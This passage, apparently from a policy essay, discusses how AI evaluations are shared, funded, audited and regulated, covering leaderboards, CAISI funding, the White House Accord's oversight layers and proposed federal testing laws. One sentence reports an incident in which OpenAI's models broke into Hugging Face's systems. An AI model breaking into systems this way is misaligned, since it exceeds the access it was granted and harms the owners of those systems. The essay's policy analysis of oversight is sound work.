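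They consider the lowest figure unrealistic. Even the higher ones leave out agents, repeated runs and models that reason at length. Testing only nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $40,000, almost a fifth of the middle estimate.

The estimate could also overstate how much sharing saves. Most of the results come from research papers, usually without the settings or the model's answers. Anyone who needs to check such a score still has to pay for the test.

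The Hugging Face article claims that if each expensive evaluation served two users, the field would save more than it does from all the methods of shrinking benchmarks combined. That seems doubtful for agent benchmarks, since a second user only halves the cost per user, and Ndzomga's method of choosing tasks saves about as much. But sharing evaluations loses no information, and it works on benchmarks that nobody knows how to shrink, such as those in which the agent trains models.

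The database's main weakness is that deposits are voluntary. Major contributors can become co-authors of the project's papers, which is a good reward for an academic but means little to a developer. Evaluators also can't fully share tests that use private tasks or unreleased models. If a bug in the first evaluator's software caused errors in the results, everyone who reuses them inherits those errors, so some tests still need to be re-run independently.

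### Publishers and leaderboards

Evaluators who want a paper accepted or a model ranked would supply more detail if they had to. Conferences could have a large effect because so many published scores come from papers. They seem to have made little use of this power, since few of the conference papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. But conferences have no influence over the scores that a developer publishes on its own website when it releases a model.

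Leaderboards have more influence over developers, and some already collect more than a score. SWE-bench keeps a public repository of submissions that describes each agent's tools. Terminal-Bench 2.0 lists a standard error beside each agent's accuracy, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows what each result cost. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run many tests themselves, so they can set their own standard for those tests. They can also stop endorsing a flawed benchmark, as both have done.

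A strict reporting rule would exclude most of the results people now publish. Every Eval Ever checks each new record automatically, but it doesn't require the temperature, token limit or host. If it required a named host, only about 2,400 of its 230,000 results would remain. The host would be easy to fill in for some of the excluded results, because certain models are available only from their developers.

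A leaderboard could instead rank only the complete results and list the others separately. Readers would still see every score, and developers who wanted a place in the ranking would have to provide the details. But if one site refused to rank OpenAI's latest model, readers could go to another site that did, so the rule would work better if several leaderboards adopted it together. Hugging Face could help because it hosts both the Every Eval Ever database and the pages where developers publish open models, and evaluators can already display benchmark results on those pages.

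### Public and pooled money

Larger public budgets would pay for tests that no single customer would buy. The Institute for Progress recommends raising the budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to $84 million a year, and suggests several sources for the money besides a direct vote by Congress. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has a research account of about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70% is flexible. Adding $74 million to CAISI's regular $10 million would take about a tenth of the flexible part, leaving less for NIST's other laboratories. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, which could pay for new equipment but not for permanent staff.

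Other government agencies could also buy evaluations from CAISI, so that those who need the results help pay for them. The think tank considers such funding too piecemeal to support even a small centre. None of this money would improve public reporting while the administration prevents CAISI from publishing its assessments.

Universities would benefit most from computing grants. According to the Hugging Face article, comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each costs more than $150,000. A grant of time on public computers helps only with open models, because researchers can't run closed models themselves. To test closed models, they need cash or credits. If the credits come from the developer, the researchers depend on the company they are testing.

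Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a developer they evaluate or depend on it financially. That standard is hard to meet if the developer pays the evaluator directly. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, which would choose the evaluators and the tests. If a formula set each company's payment, no company could punish a critical report by paying less. A 0.2% fee on OpenAI's 2026 computing budget would raise about $100 million, more than the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI.

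The closest existing proposal is a bill called the EPIC Act, which would create a non-profit NIST Foundation to take money from companies and philanthropists and support NIST's work, including CAISI's. But the contributions would be voluntary, and the Institute for Progress expects them to pay for fellowships and partnerships, not CAISI's core testing. A compulsory fee would need a different law. Even then, the fund would need a board that the paying companies didn't control, or the evaluators would depend on them indirectly.

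Governments and philanthropists who pay for evaluations could also make a complete record a condition of the grant, with any dangerous parts kept private. This would be easy to enforce but would affect only evaluators who need grants.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company agreed to monitor the abilities and behaviour of its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

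Each company has since agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

The Accord could reveal problems that a company's own staff missed or played down. It is less likely to help outsiders check a score, because the auditor checks whether the company's controls work and none of the four layers calls for publishing test results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is also no common auditor or single method of testing, so two companies could both pass their audits after measuring different things. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use those meetings to adopt a common format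 for reporting tests.

Nothing in the Accord is legally binding. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Its value will therefore depend heavily on the auditors. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports widespread questions about both the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October.

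### What laws and proposed laws require

According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards describing the abilities and risks of particular models. The public can learn from these documents which dangers a company looked for and what it concluded. But a developer could describe a test and its result at length without giving the prompts, token limits or answers that an outsider needs to re-run it.

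The EU's Code of Practice comes closer because it requires evaluations to be reproducible. However, a test may be reproducible only by the developer's staff or by a regulator with access to the records. Batzner and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act requires reproducible risk assessments, although evaluators don't yet have the common reporting standards needed for reproducibility.

European regulators receive some information directly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about its models' break-in at Hugging Face. It also cites assessments suggesting that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events. An incident report can help a regulator decide what to investigate, but it can't replace a test record because it covers only cases in which something has visibly gone wrong.

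The US government keeps its voluntary framework for testing models before release confidential, so the public can't tell what it asks developers to report. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework.

Anthropic proposed its own federal framework in June. It would require developers to test for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and publish a summary of the results for each. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator. This would add regular reporting and outside scrutiny, but readers would still get only a summary of the tests.

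Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further at the end of November with what he called an early outline of possible legislation. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on using AI to build better AI, and limits on the pace of the most advanced development. Testing would be mandatory, and government agencies or organisations they license would carry it out, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* adds that companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and that the government could block a model it judged unsafe.

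These rules would determine who has to test a model and when. For the tests to be reproducible, the eventual law would also have to specify what records to keep and who could see them. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so a state could add such a requirement itself.

Mandatory testing also needs a tester with enough capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each evaluation takes one team two weeks. The evaluations would take 60 team-weeks a year, so a single team would fall behind even if the releases were evenly spaced, and some models could be released before their evaluations were finished.

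The same analysis questions whether private companies should do the testing. It suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But the team would need public money and permission to publish.

### Objections to compulsory reporting

One objection is that companies would produce paperwork that reveals little. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone can define them so that a determined company couldn't game them. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 in addition to its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another that they actually use.

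That is a serious problem for written assessments, in which a company can describe its work in vague or flattering terms, but less so for records of answers and marks. If a developer had falsified 5% of the marks in a large test, an auditor who regraded 60 answers chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false mark. An audit like this can't show whether the developer chose an easy test or made a poor effort to bring out the model's abilities, so regulators would still need people who understand the tests.

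Another objection is that regulation favours large companies. If complying with a law cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. Large companies may even support regulation for that reason. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when companies turn regulation to their own advantage.

Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt small companies, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because Anthropic already does much of what Amodei proposes and its large rivals would have more to change. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, which suggests that the aim isn't only to hold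 back competitors.

Reporting how a test was run also costs much less than getting a licence, since the test harness can save the settings and answers automatically. Secret rules can favour large companies too. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the confidential federal framework, which the government had discussed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading companies at the White House.

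Industry pressure has already weakened that framework. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, a draft of the June order would have given the government 90 days to review new models. After objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, the final version allowed 30.

Developers also worry that disclosure would help competitors or attackers. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see sensitive material and publish their conclusions. This is reasonable for information about training methods, but a token limit or the wording of a benchmark question reveals little about them. Transcripts are more sensitive because a competitor could train a model on them, and those from tests of weapons knowledge could be dangerous. A law could require developers to publish the settings and scores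 of ordinary tests and give the sensitive transcripts only to a regulator or an auditor.

Finally, a law could force companies to keep using bad tests. If Congress had passed a law in 2024 requiring every developer to report a score on SWE-bench Verified, companies would still have to report it, even though OpenAI has since abandoned the test as flawed. A safer law would require a complete record of whatever tests a developer relies on, and let a standards body such as NIST decide and update what that record must include. Developers could then choose tests that made their models look good, so the regulator would also need the power to add its own. Under Anthropic's framework, the government would similarly review the thresholds at least once a year, because the computing power needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall.
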